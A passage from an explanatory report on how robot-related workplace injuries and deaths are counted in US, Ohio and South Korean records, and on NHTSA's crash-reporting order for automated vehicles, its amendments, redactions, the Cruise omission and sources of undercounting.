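The gap may be wider when both counts cover the same years. Layne's table has 32 deaths from 1992 to 2012 and nine from 2013 to 2017, but doesn't break them down by year. The total for 1992 to 2015 must therefore be between 32 and 41, which is 20 to 29 fewer than the earlier figure.

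NIOSH didn't say in its announcement how the figure of 61 was reached, and Layne doesn't mention it. There seems to be no published explanation of the difference, so the two suggested here are guesses. The earlier researchers may have counted deaths whose narratives contained a keyword, without checking as strictly whether a robot was involved. Layne doesn't report how many matches the manual review rejected, but in a similar search of Ohio injury claims, described below, reviewers rejected more than half. Or the earlier researchers may have used a broader definition of a robot, perhaps one that included remote-controlled or automatic machines.

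Layne's count of 41 deaths is the better figure to cite, because Layne published the keywords and the rule for inclusion, so others can judge what the search would miss. It is best cited as a minimum. The older count of 61 is not evidence that Layne overlooked 20 deaths, since nobody outside NIOSH can tell what those deaths were. NIOSH now gives 41 on its overview page, but 61 still appears in the trade press, for example in Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*.

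NIOSH could also miss a death altogether. Sanderson and colleagues called the 1984 die-casting death the first publicly documented robot death in the United States. They seem not to have known about Robert Williams's death in Michigan in 1979, which Layne names as the first. They described four robot deaths in Japan but did not mention his.

NIOSH learned of the 1984 case because a county coroner voluntarily reported it to a project that collected deaths involving products for the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The project shared work-related cases with NIOSH. If the coroner had not reported it, the institute might have missed that death too.

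### Severe injuries reported to OSHA

Deaths are rare, so researchers have also looked for robots in records of nonfatal injuries. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022, or about ten a year, in the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA.

Fixed robots caused 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. Knowing which body parts are injured is useful for prevention, because a sensor that detects a whole person may not detect a hand. Sanders and colleagues recommend collision avoidance systems that can recognize individual limbs and fingers.

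77 is much too low as a national count because the reports leave out deaths and less severe injuries. For example, if a robot gives a worker a concussion and a hospital treats the worker and sends them home the same day, the reports do not include the injury.

The federal data also omit most injuries in the 21 states that run their own safety programs for private employers. These include California and Washington, as well as Michigan, Indiana, Kentucky and Tennessee, which have large car industries. The data therefore probably leave out many workplaces with robots. Michigan had six of the deaths in Layne's count, but a worker who lost a finger to a robot in a Michigan car plant would normally not be among the 77.

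The reports that do exist often lack detail. Sanders and colleagues ask for more detailed and structured narratives, and later researchers have suggested that employers give the robot's model number. Without the model number, nobody can check whether one model keeps injuring people in the same way.

Later work has misquoted Sanders and colleagues' count of 77 accidents. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) gives the right number but dates the accidents from 2015 to 2024. This adds two years that the study did not cover and lowers the yearly average from almost ten to fewer than eight. Other researchers have described the 77 accidents as 77 injuries, although they caused 93 injuries.

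### Compensation claims in Ohio

The largest collection of robot injury records comes from Ohio. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the claims of the Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation, which insures about two-thirds of the state's workers. Each claim includes a narrative of one to three sentences.

The Ohio team searched for many more words than Layne did. Their list included "manipulator" and "effector", two of the words that Layne later regretted leaving out. It also included terms for drones, robot parts such as servo motors, and the teach pendant, a hand-held device for programming a robot, as well as misspellings such as "robto" and "autonomuos".

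A list this long brings in many claims unrelated to robots. Three reviewers independently rated each of the search's 2,399 candidates on a five-point scale from definitely robot-related to definitely not. They included a claim if all three rated it definitely or probably robot-related, and they discussed uncertain claims until they agreed. They confirmed 1,076 claims, or 45 percent.

Most of these injuries were minor. In 917 of the claims, or 85 percent, the insurer paid only for medical care, and the worker missed no more than seven days of work. Half of all claims cost $532 or less. But six workers could never work again, and their claims made up about half of the total cost of $8.3 million. Only one claim was for death benefits.

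The definition of a robot-related claim was also broad. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 623 claims, but 222 involved overexertion, such as a strained back from lifting robot parts or feeding material to a robot, and another 114 were slips, trips and falls. The robot had no power in at least 202 cases. Such claims are relevant to a study of working around robots, but counting them would give a poor estimate of how often robots hit people.

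Suresh and colleagues also classify 76 percent of the claims as "collaborative", but this is weak evidence that the newer robots designed to share space with people cause most of the injuries. The category covers tasks such as welding, assembly and material handling, which ordinary industrial robots also do. The claims also go back to 2001, when robots designed for close work with people were barely on the market.

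Even this large collection leaves out the self-employed and many temporary or casual workers. Some injured workers also never file a claim, because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system. Most very large employers are missing too, because Ohio lets financially stable companies insure themselves. That is a serious gap in a study of robots, since big car plants have so many of them.

The death counts give some idea of the gap. Layne counted six deaths in Ohio from 1992 to 2017. If those were spread evenly, about four would have fallen in the 17 years that both studies cover, but the claims include only one death in 20 years. Numbers this small could differ by chance, and a claim for a death may not have mentioned the robot. Companies missing from the claims data probably also explain part of the difference, because at least 29 of Layne's 41 deaths occurred at employers with more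 than 100 workers.

### Why Ohio's total is larger than the national one

It seems odd that one state had 1,076 robot injuries over 20 years when federal reports for about half of the country's workers have 77 accidents over eight years. The Ohio study's longer period explains only part of the difference, since Ohio averaged about 54 claims a year and the federal reports about ten accidents.

The main reason is the severity threshold, since most of the medical-only claims would not have triggered a report to OSHA. Removing them leaves 159 claims in which the worker missed at least eight days, or about eight claims a year. That is still close to the national figure, but a broken wrist or a bad back can keep someone off work for weeks without a hospital admission.

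Amputations show the difference more clearly, because employers must report them to OSHA and workers are very likely to file claims for them. They were among the most common injuries in the federal reports on fixed robots. In Ohio, they were so rare that Suresh and colleagues grouped them with other diagnoses that each had fewer than five cases. The most common diagnoses there were open wounds (328) and bruises (304). The Ohio total is large because it includes many injuries that employers don't have to report to OSHA, and robots there may be no more dangerous than elsewhere.

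Other differences also raise the Ohio count relative to OSHA's. The Ohio keyword list was long, and its rule included strains and falls. Some employers also fail to send OSHA required reports. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes.

| Search | Records | Years | Robot cases | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association for Advancing Automation | OSHA incident reports | 1984–2013 | 37 | 27 |
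| Layne | CFOI | 1992–2017 | 41 | 41 |
| Sanders and colleagues | OSHA severe injury reports | 2015–2022 | 77 | None, because the system excludes deaths |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 1 |

Nearly three-quarters of the robot accidents in OSHA's incident reports are fatal, compared with about one in a thousand in the Ohio compensation claims. OSHA's incident reports concentrate on the worst accidents, while compensation claims include cuts and bruises, so neither figure is the chance that a robot accident will kill someone.

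### Records from South Korea and Japan

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) gives a national count of robot injuries for South Korea. Using labor ministry statistics and reports from the country's occupational safety agency, it lists 369 accidents that injured robot operators from 2009 to 2019, or about 34 a year. All but 14 of the 369 happened in manufacturing. The robot caught or crushed part of the worker's body in 191 cases and collided with the worker in 134.

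Korean workers, like American ones, often got hurt while dealing with a problem. Lee and colleagues classified 43 percent of the accidents as maintenance and 46 percent as normal operation. But the accidents during operation typically involved abnormal tasks, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. Layne would probably have counted some of these as maintenance, because Layne's maintenance category included clearing jams. The lower maintenance share in Korea, 43 percent compared with 59 percent in Layne's study, is therefore not evidence that maintenance is safer there.

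The Korean figures are also inconsistent. Lee and colleagues say that the yearly number of accidents ranged from 27 to 49, with the lowest in 2007, a year outside their period. They also cite an earlier investigation of 273 accidents from 2011 to 2015, but even at 49 a year, five years would yield only 245. And if 273 of the 369 accidents happened in those five years, the other six years would have averaged 16, well below the stated minimum of 27. The earlier investigation must have used a different definition or different records, or one of the numbers is wrong. The total of 369 may still be right, but inferring a trend from these figures is risky.

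Lee and colleagues repeat a claim that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries. Without a common threshold for what counts as an accident, the difference could reflect more complete reporting as easily as more danger.

The early literature on Japan mostly describes cases rather than counting them. The four deaths that Sanderson and colleagues summarize resemble the American ones. One repairman climbed a safety fence while the robot was running, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. Another worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach. An older Japanese study of 18 injuries found that unauthorized entry into the robot's space was an important factor. These accounts are good evidence of how such accidents happen, and they helped NIOSH see a pattern from only five deaths. But they can't show how common the accidents were.

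### The new codes and the years since 2017

In 2023, the United States replaced version 2.01 of its injury codes (OIICS), which had applied since 2011, with version 3.01, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC*. The change causes a series break in both CFOI and the survey of nonfatal injuries.

It is less clear whether the final revision has a separate code for robots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2020 *Request for Comment* on the draft gave drones and self-driving vehicles as examples of new technologies with codes, but did not mention robots. Layne's 2023 paper says that the bureau was exploring separate robot codes. Anyone planning to count robot deaths from 2023 onward would first need to check the list of injury sources in the version 3.01 manual.

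A separate code would help a great deal, but if the count rose in 2023, part of the rise might come from staff recognizing robots that they would previously have coded as assembly machines. The simplest way to check would be to run Layne's keyword search on the same deaths and compare the two lists. Researchers could also recode older deaths by hand, as Layne did, although they would still depend on what staff wrote at the time.

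A code would probably not find every case either. In a presentation on its survey of nonfatal injuries, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that two experts who coded the same narratives agreed only about 70 percent of the time. A robot code might be easier to apply than most.

No one seems to have published a national count of robot deaths for the years after 2017. NIOSH's robotics center is responsible for monitoring injury trends, but the only death count it lists is Layne's. In mid-2026, the institute's overview page still gave figures only through 2017.

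The deaths have continued. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" list 20 accidents from January 2019 to February 2024. OSHA marks nine as fatal, though it attributes one death to natural causes. The headlines for three of the other eight clearly name a robot as the machine involved: a robot arm, a spot-welding robot and a robotic palletizer. Among the other five, one worker died while lubricating rollers and a wind-up machine crushed another, so the keyword may sometimes mean only that a robot was part of the equipment. The list is also partial, and adding these eight deaths to Layne's 41 would be a mistake.

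A better source for nonfatal injuries has recently become available in the individual records of 883,372 injuries and illnesses that employers sent OSHA for 2023. Many of these were far too minor for a severe injury report. According to the National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025), OSHA has for the first time given such records OIICS codes, based on the employers' descriptions. Researchers could search those descriptions with the Ohio keywords to get a national figure more comparable to Ohio's. About 61 percent of the records come from workplaces with 250 or more employees, so they may also cover some of the large companies missing from the Ohio claims.

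## Requiring companies to report automated vehicle crashes

People counting robot injuries had to search records that employers, insurers and government staff had written for other reasons, often without using the word "robot". For automated vehicles, NHTSA instead ordered companies to report crashes. Under its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, the company states which type of automation was on, so nobody has to search for keywords. But a company has to report a crash only if NHTSA has put the company on a list, the automation was on at or shortly before the crash, the harm was serious enough, and the company has heard about the crash, so the data omit crashes that fail any of these conditions.

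### Who must report, and which crashes

NHTSA served the first order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). By May 2026, the list of companies required to report had 106 names. It includes carmakers, robotaxi operators, driverless truck developers, and suppliers such as the chipmakers NVIDIA and Qualcomm. Private owners, independent car dealers and government bodies have no duty to report, and a new company has none until NHTSA adds it to the list.

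The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, and it covers only crashes on public roads. A company's vehicle can be involved without hitting anything. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and the car behind swerves into a cyclist, the robotaxi counts as involved when somebody alleges that its braking contributed. Near misses don't count, and in 2026 NHTSA declined to add them because of the extra work for companies.

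The severity triggers described earlier apply to every vehicle in the crash, so an air bag that goes off in the other car is enough to require a report. The company has five days to report, but ADS crashes that are reportable only because of property damage go into a monthly report, due on the 15th of the following month. If the company later learns something materially new about a crash in a five-day report, such as a more severe injury, it must send an update.

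### The 30-second window

The order treats a system as engaged if it was on at any moment between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. At 65 mph, a car covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds. A system also counts as engaged if the driver tried to switch it off during that period and it stayed on, or if the handover was still under way.

NHTSA says it set the window because people need time to take over from a machine and may be confused about whether it is still driving. The window also covers crashes like those at emergency scenes, described earlier, where Autopilot often switched off just before impact.

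The length of the window is disputed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade body, asked NHTSA to cut it to five seconds, in line with a United Nations regulation that European countries use. In the Autopilot investigation, 43 of the 55 crashes that followed an accidental switch-off happened within five seconds. The shorter window could therefore have excluded up to 12 crashes, or about a fifth, even though the drivers may have thought the car was still steering.

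A long window also has a drawback, because it includes more crashes that happen after a driver has deliberately taken over. NHTSA kept the 30-second window but invited research on how long it should be. Publishing the number of seconds between the system switching off and the impact would largely settle the question, since analysts could then apply whichever window they preferred.

### What a company has to know

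A company's duty to report begins when it receives "notice" of a crash. The order defines notice broadly to include a news story, a lawsuit, a customer's phone call or a signal from the car, whether or not the company has verified the information. But the order doesn't require a company to look for crashes or to gather more facts about the ones it has reported.

Suppose three cars hit identical barriers with their automation on, and in each case an air bag goes off but nobody is badly hurt. Probably only two of the crashes would be reported. The first car is a robotaxi, and its operator learns of the crash almost immediately because the car sends data and somebody has to fetch it. The second is a private car with Level 2 driver assistance that sends crash data to its maker, so the maker can tell that the air bag went off and whether the system was on. The third is a private car that sends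 nothing. Its owner calls an insurer and a repair shop, and the maker never hears of the crash. Even if the owner did complain to the maker, they may not mention that driver assistance was on.

NHTSA warns on its data page that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry (data sent automatically from the car) may report more crashes than others because it knows about more of them. Ranking carmakers by their number of Level 2 reports would therefore penalize those that monitor their cars most closely.

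A company may not learn of a crash until weeks later, as happened with the two fatal Ford crashes mentioned earlier. Ford collected data from cars with BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, to evaluate the system, but had not set up the program to transmit crash information. Consumer Reports (2026) cites the NTSB's finding that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks later. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators called. Because the reporting deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash, a report on the Philadelphia crash could have arrived a month after the event and still been on time. The most recent months in NHTSA's files are therefore always likely to be incomplete.

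Those crashes killed people, so investigators looked into them and called Ford. A crash that sets off an air bag and causes a few bruises attracts much less attention, and a manufacturer without telemetry may never hear of most crashes like that.

Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to close this gap by requiring any manufacturer that can receive data from its cars to use that ability to find and report crashes. NHTSA replied that its definition already covers information from any source and kept it unchanged. The carmakers think the definition is too broad. Their trade body says companies must check every crash they hear of, and that they already sent NHTSA about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year from 2018 to 2022 under an older reporting system.

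NHTSA's reply doesn't really answer Consumer Reports' objection. The definition of information is broad, but a company that collects less information still has less to report. Basing the duty to report on what companies are technically able to collect would help, though some carmakers might be tempted to remove that ability. The NTSB recommends that new Level 2 cars automatically notify their makers of serious crashes. This avoids that problem but wouldn't cover the millions of cars already on the road.

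### How the rules changed

NHTSA issued the first version, *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), on June 29, 2021. That August, NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) moved reporting to a new web form without changing which crashes counted. Two later amendments changed the rules, effective May 15, 2023, and June 16, 2025.

| Type of crash | 2021 version | 2023 version | 2025 version |
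|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital trip or vulnerable road user | One day, with an update at ten days | One day, with an update at ten days | Five days |
| Air bag only | One day, with an update at ten days | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away only, ADS | One day, with an update at ten days | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away only, Level 2 | One day, with an update at ten days | Five days | No report |
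| Any other ADS crash | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, but not if another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle and damage is likely to be $1,000 or less |

Within six months of the first order, NHTSA (2021) decided that one day was too little time to report crashes involving only an air bag deployment or a tow-away. The 2023 amendment extended the deadline for these crashes and revised the definition of "engaged", as the lawyers Walters and Watkins (2023) describe in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*.

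In 2025 NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes as well. Companies had complained that they needed staff on call every weekend and holiday, and that haste led to mistakes. NHTSA acknowledged that its own follow-up often didn't start for several days, and said that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, whatever the deadline. The longer deadline does little harm to crash counts, since it delays reports without removing crashes from the data. It might also make first reports more accurate.

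The other two changes do remove crashes from the reports. The maker of a Level 2 car no longer has to report a crash in which the car is wrecked and towed away but no air bag goes off, nobody goes to hospital and no vulnerable road user is hit. NHTSA kept the tow-away trigger for ADS vehicles because it thinks systems that do all the driving need closer oversight.

Before June 2025, companies had to report every ADS crash. The $1,000 test for minor crashes was meant to exclude many cases in which another vehicle bumps into a stationary robotaxi. The carmakers say it excludes too few, because even a gentle knock to a car covered in sensors can cost more than $1,000 to repair. If so, whether a bump must be reported depends partly on the price of the parts it damages. A fixed dollar limit will also make more crashes reportable as repair costs rise.

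### The series break in June 2025

These changes create a break in the data series at June 16, 2025. NHTSA publishes the reports from before and after that date in separate files, and a chart that simply joins them would be misleading.

In an invented example, companies report 100 ADS crashes in one month before the change and 100 in one month a year later. Of the first 100, 20 were light knocks from other cars that the new definition excludes. Crashes that meet the new definition therefore rose by 25%, from 80 to 100, even though the reported total stayed the same.

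The new rule could have a sizeable effect because it excludes some crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one. Most of the ADS crashes that Wiacek analyzed were of this type. The rule is hard to apply to older reports, though, because it depends on what a company would have expected the damage to cost.

Other changes took effect at the same time. Under the earlier versions, a carmaker, a software developer and a fleet operator might each report the same crash. Now one report is normally enough unless the companies have different information, so the number of reports can fall even if the number of crashes doesn't. NHTSA used to sort crashes for its ADS chart by whether the vehicle had an ADS. It now sorts them by which system the company says was engaged, and omits from the charts any reports that don't specify the system.

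For a continuous series, a researcher can use only crashes with a death, a hospital trip or an air bag deployment, which every version covered. Strikes on pedestrians and cyclists are nearly as safe to include, but a few older cases may not match because NHTSA describes the old trigger as a crash that "involved" a vulnerable road user and the new one as a "strike". The researcher should also count crashes instead of reports. NHTSA adds an identifier to link reports on the same crash, but it can be wrong or missing if a company entered the vehicle's details incorrectly.

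### How many reports NHTSA expects

In its 2026 request to continue the program, NHTSA estimated that it would receive 3,704 Level 2 crash reports and 5,425 ADS crash reports a year. It made these estimates because federal agencies have to estimate how much work a form will create. The figures are forecasts of paperwork and shouldn't be cited as counts of actual crashes.

The ADS figure consists of 2,810 five-day reports and 2,615 monthly reports of lesser crashes. Level 2 crashes have no monthly category. Without the monthly reports, the order reverses, with 3,704 reports for Level 2 and 2,810 for ADS, even though a tow-away alone is still enough to require an ADS report. This still isn't a comparison of safety, for the reasons given earlier, but it shows how much of the ADS total comes from crashes with minor damage.

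The same request gives a total of 9,574 "responses" a year, but this includes 445 updates to earlier reports, so it is not a count of crashes.

NHTSA first called the Level 2 estimate a high-end figure, but later said it was consistent with the number of reports arriving under the new rules. The ADS estimate is harder to judge. Wiacek's data contain 1,493 ADS crashes over four years, and NHTSA now expects more than three times as many in one year. Robotaxi fleets have grown quickly, which may explain much of the difference, but NHTSA doesn't show how it reached its estimate.

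The carmakers think the Level 2 estimate is too low. They point out that Level 2 features were in about a quarter of vehicles from model year 2021 and a third from 2023, and that by 2025 roughly half of new vehicles were available with one common type. More such cars should mean more reports. But the 18,000 yearly claims they cite include cars without any automation, so that figure is better evidence of how many claims they have to sort through than of how many crashes are reportable. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours to compile and submit, and that the whole industry will spend about 19,200 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous rules. It doesn't separately count the time companies spend on crashes that turn out not to be reportable.

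### Whether the order is still in force

The 2025 order runs for three years from April 24, 2025, the date it was issued, so it should expire in April 2028. The law firm Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* gives an expiry date of April 2026. That would fit a three-year term starting with the 2023 version, but the 2025 order replaced that version and set its own term.

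A federal agency also needs permission from the White House Office of Management and Budget to collect information from the public, and people don't have to answer a request that lacks a valid approval number. The budget office approved the crash reports for three years on March 6, 2023. In March 2026, NHTSA asked to extend a "currently approved" collection. By late May, it was instead asking to reinstate a "previously approved" one, which suggests that the permission had lapsed. It is unclear whether the budget office has since renewed it. A lapse might give a company a legal argument for not reporting, but companies have kept filing, as the Waymo and Tesla reports from September 2026 show.

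NHTSA has also kept using the reports. On May 6, 2026, it opened an investigation into Avride, which runs automated cars in Texas, after reviewing crash videos and Avride's reports under the order. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, says the crashes raised doubts about how the cars changed lanes and responded to other vehicles and to stationary objects partly blocking the lane.

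NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. According to Honigman, the agency had meant to propose the rule in November 2025, but in May 2026 it still described the rule as planned. Sidley, another law firm, says the rule could also widen the reporting requirements. The carmakers object to the order partly because NHTSA imposed it without the usual public rulemaking, which they consider wrong for a system that will soon cover most new cars. A permanent rule would address that complaint, but any change in definitions would create another break in the data series.

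Congress might add a separate source of records. In late May 2026, a House committee approved a transport bill that includes incident reporting for commercial automated vehicles, such as driverless trucks. A different agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, would oversee the reporting.

### What companies can keep from the public

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information. These are the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions the system was designed for, and the crash narrative. NHTSA also removes personal details. It gives the month of the crash but not the day, and leaves out the last six digits of the vehicle identification number.

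To withhold a narrative, a company marks the confidential words with brackets and sends NHTSA a separate request explaining why. NHTSA tells companies to keep these requests narrow. But once a company has properly filed one, the agency keeps the text confidential until its chief counsel decides, so the public can't read the text while a request is pending, just as if NHTSA had granted it.

Without these fields, an outsider can count the crash but can hardly classify it. The version would show which software was driving, the second field would show whether the driver was using the software where it wasn't meant to work, and the narrative would describe what the car did.

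Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets, but argues that what happened in a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law on business secrets and privacy bars it from giving the withheld text even to state governments. It added that it allows confidentiality claims for only three fields, and promised to keep reviewing whether it could release more.

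In its comments to NHTSA, the carmakers' trade body said that its members support transparency but that the published data have limited value for analysis without the number of vehicles or miles driven. It didn't defend the redactions. The criticism is fair for crash rates based on the data, but it is no reason to withhold narratives, which are useful for understanding a single crash even when mileage is unknown.

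Companies can publish narratives when they choose to. Tesla's account of its robotaxi hitting a pothole in Dallas is public, for example.

### Fatal Tesla crashes with the narrative withheld

Tesla has been much less open about several deaths involving its driver assistance. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025, each of which killed the driver of a 2020 Model 3 that had stopped in a live freeway lane. On October 6, on Interstate 4 in Florida, a truck knocked one car into a second truck. On October 31, in Mesa, Arizona, a Ford pickup hit the other from behind.

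In both reports to NHTSA, Tesla said it had verified that driver assistance was engaged, and gave the car's speed as zero. It withheld all three fields. The public therefore can't tell from the reports why either car stopped. The software may have reacted to something that wasn't there, the driver may have become unresponsive, or the car may have had a mechanical fault. The public also can't tell from the reports whether the system was Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, which is why headlines about these crashes tend to name both.

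Fred Lambert, a journalist at the news site Electrek, connected these deaths to Tesla's reports. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, set out to match redacted reports with fatal crashes already known from other sources. The Arizona case had appeared a day earlier in Lambert (2026), *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*.

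In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that a Tesla had crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed Phillip Eastman. Tesla had again reported that the system was engaged and redacted the details. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more deaths found in the redacted federal records.

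These reports are enough to include the crashes in a count of deaths with driver assistance engaged, but they don't establish that the software caused any of them. Matching is also practical only for crashes that somebody has written about, which are usually fatal. There would be little to match with thousands of air bag crashes.

### The European rule

UN Regulation 171, which the carmakers held up as a model, itself requires reporting. A manufacturer must tell the authority that approved its system about any "safety-critical occurrence" it becomes aware of, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. The report is due "as soon as practical", with no fixed number of days.

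This rule has the same weakness as NHTSA's because it depends on what the manufacturer knows. The carmakers also cite it selectively. They asked NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports altogether, but the regulation they quoted applies to driver assistance systems, which include Level 2. The Netherlands used the regulation in April 2026 to approve the supervised version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, in which the driver must watch the road.

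The European rule doesn't guarantee more openness either. According to Popa, the Dutch regulator sealed its safety review of the Tesla system at the company's request. NHTSA at least publishes a record of each reported crash, though some records omit the most useful parts.

### What Cruise left out

A company can also file a report on time and still mislead the regulator. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its first reports to NHTSA.

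California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

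The omission would have changed how people classified the crash, though not a simple count, because Cruise did report the crash. From the first reports, it looked as if another driver had pushed a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi that could do little about it. Including the dragging makes it clear that the robotaxi's own behavior worsened her injuries.

Under the current order, NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise's civil penalty was about 1 percent of that maximum, though the suspension of its permits probably cost it far more. NHTSA still doesn't verify every report. It looks for omissions by checking police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints, which are most likely to exist when a crash has seriously hurt someone.

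## Estimating how many cases were missed

Just as NHTSA checks company reports against other records, researchers can compare entire lists of injuries, deaths or crashes. Matching two lists case by case shows how many cases on each list are missing from the other. Under certain assumptions, researchers can also estimate how many cases are missing from both.

### The steps between an injury and a count

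Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, explain undercounting with a model of successive filters. An injury must pass through several steps before it appears in official statistics, and some injuries are lost at each one. The model comes from Australian researchers, who noted that the injuries left after each step will usually be fewer and more severe.

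One of the Ohio compensation claims makes a good example. Suresh and colleagues describe a worker who reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch. A wheel moved and ran over his hand. Suppose the hand was badly bruised but not broken. For the injury to count in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of nonfatal injuries, which relies on employers' injury logs, the following would have to happen:

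1. The worker decides that the injury is worth mentioning and tells a supervisor.
2. The supervisor accepts that it happened at work.
3. The worker gets medical treatment beyond first aid, takes a full day off, or moves to lighter duties.
4. The employer enters the injury in the log.
5. The bureau selects that workplace for its sample, and the employer passes on what is in the log.

To count it as a robot injury, somebody must also have written down that a robot was involved.

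Many workers never report their injuries. Azaroff and colleagues cite a study of 98 employees at several industrial facilities, in which more than 85 percent had work-related injuries or illnesses and 30 percent had lost time or worked under restrictions because of them. Fewer than 5 percent had officially reported a problem. Some feared discipline or being labelled a complainer, and the company rewarded low injury counts. In a survey of hospital service workers in Baltimore, 42 of the 108 who had been hurt in the past year had left at least one injury unreported. The two results differ too much to support a general correction factor. The worker in Ohio might also have worried about blame, since he had reached under a vehicle that could still move.

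Employers also fail to record some cases. In 1997 OSHA cited a plastic molding plant where the human resources manager logged only injuries that required a hospital stay, cost more than $200 to treat, or led to three doctor's appointments. A bruised hand could easily have gone unrecorded under those rules. Even careful employers miss cases. Researchers studying large semiconductor companies with an unusually strong commitment to record keeping found 101 injuries that belonged in the OSHA logs, but the logs included only 61 of them.

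Broader audits found smaller gaps. In 1987 OSHA officers checked 200 manufacturing workplaces and found that the logs omitted about 10 percent of all injuries and illnesses and 25 percent of those that caused lost workdays. A 1998 study of more than 250 workplaces had similar results. But such audits probably miss injuries that workers never mentioned, so they measure only part of the undercount.

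The bureau weights each sampled workplace to represent others like it, so sampling doesn't itself cause an undercount. But the weights also multiply omissions, as CDC's *Nonfatal Occupational Injury Surveillance Data* points out. If a workplace represents 50 similar ones, leaving one injury out of its log lowers the national estimate by about 50 injuries.

A logged injury may still not be identifiable as a robot injury. According to *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*, from 1992 the bureau published details of the worker and the event only for injuries that kept the worker off work for at least one day, apart from some later pilot tests. If a worker saw a doctor about an injured hand and went straight back to work, the injury would be counted in the total, but no published detail would connect it to a robot.

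### Why fewer deaths go missing

Now suppose the vehicle had crushed the worker to death. An ambulance crew, the police, a coroner and the employer would all know, and a local reporter might too. Most of them would produce a document that could lead CFOI staff to the death, so the census could still include it even if it was missing from one source.

Deaths are easy to miss without this variety of sources. *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed* (Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, 2006) cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences report that the bureau's estimates at the time missed half of acute work-related deaths. The bureau created the census in response.

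A single document is much less reliable. US death certificates have a box labelled "Injury at Work". In *Assessing the accuracy of the death certificate injury at work box*, Oliveri, Wang and Rosenman (2020) compared it with the records of a Michigan program that identifies work deaths from many sources. They examined certificates for 2,156 work deaths from 2001 to 2016 and found "Yes" marked on 1,576 of them, or 73.1 percent. The yearly share fell from 79.8 percent in 2001 to about 63 percent in 2016.

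This could have happened without people becoming more careless with the form. Manufacturing deaths, for which the box is fairly accurate, fell from 15.5 percent of the total to 8.9 percent. The Michigan program may also have become better at finding the deaths that certificates miss.

How accurate the box is also depends on how the person died. After adjusting for industry and other differences, Oliveri and colleagues estimated that it identified 84 percent of machine-related deaths but only 61 percent of motor vehicle deaths. A death on a factory floor is obviously a work death, but a coroner may not know that a driver was working. Death certificates therefore probably identify a larger share of factory workers killed by robots than of couriers or test drivers killed in automated vehicles.

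Combining sources greatly reduces the share of deaths missed. If one source misses 27 percent of deaths and another independently misses 27 percent, only about 7 percent will be missing from both. A third independent source with the same miss rate would reduce this to about 2 percent. In practice the gain is smaller, because sources often share information. For example, a coroner and a journalist may both rely on the same police report.

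Layne had to find robot deaths by keyword, so the count could be incomplete even if the census included every death. If every document about a death called the guided vehicle a "cart", adding more documents would not help the search find it.

### Crashes that never reach the police

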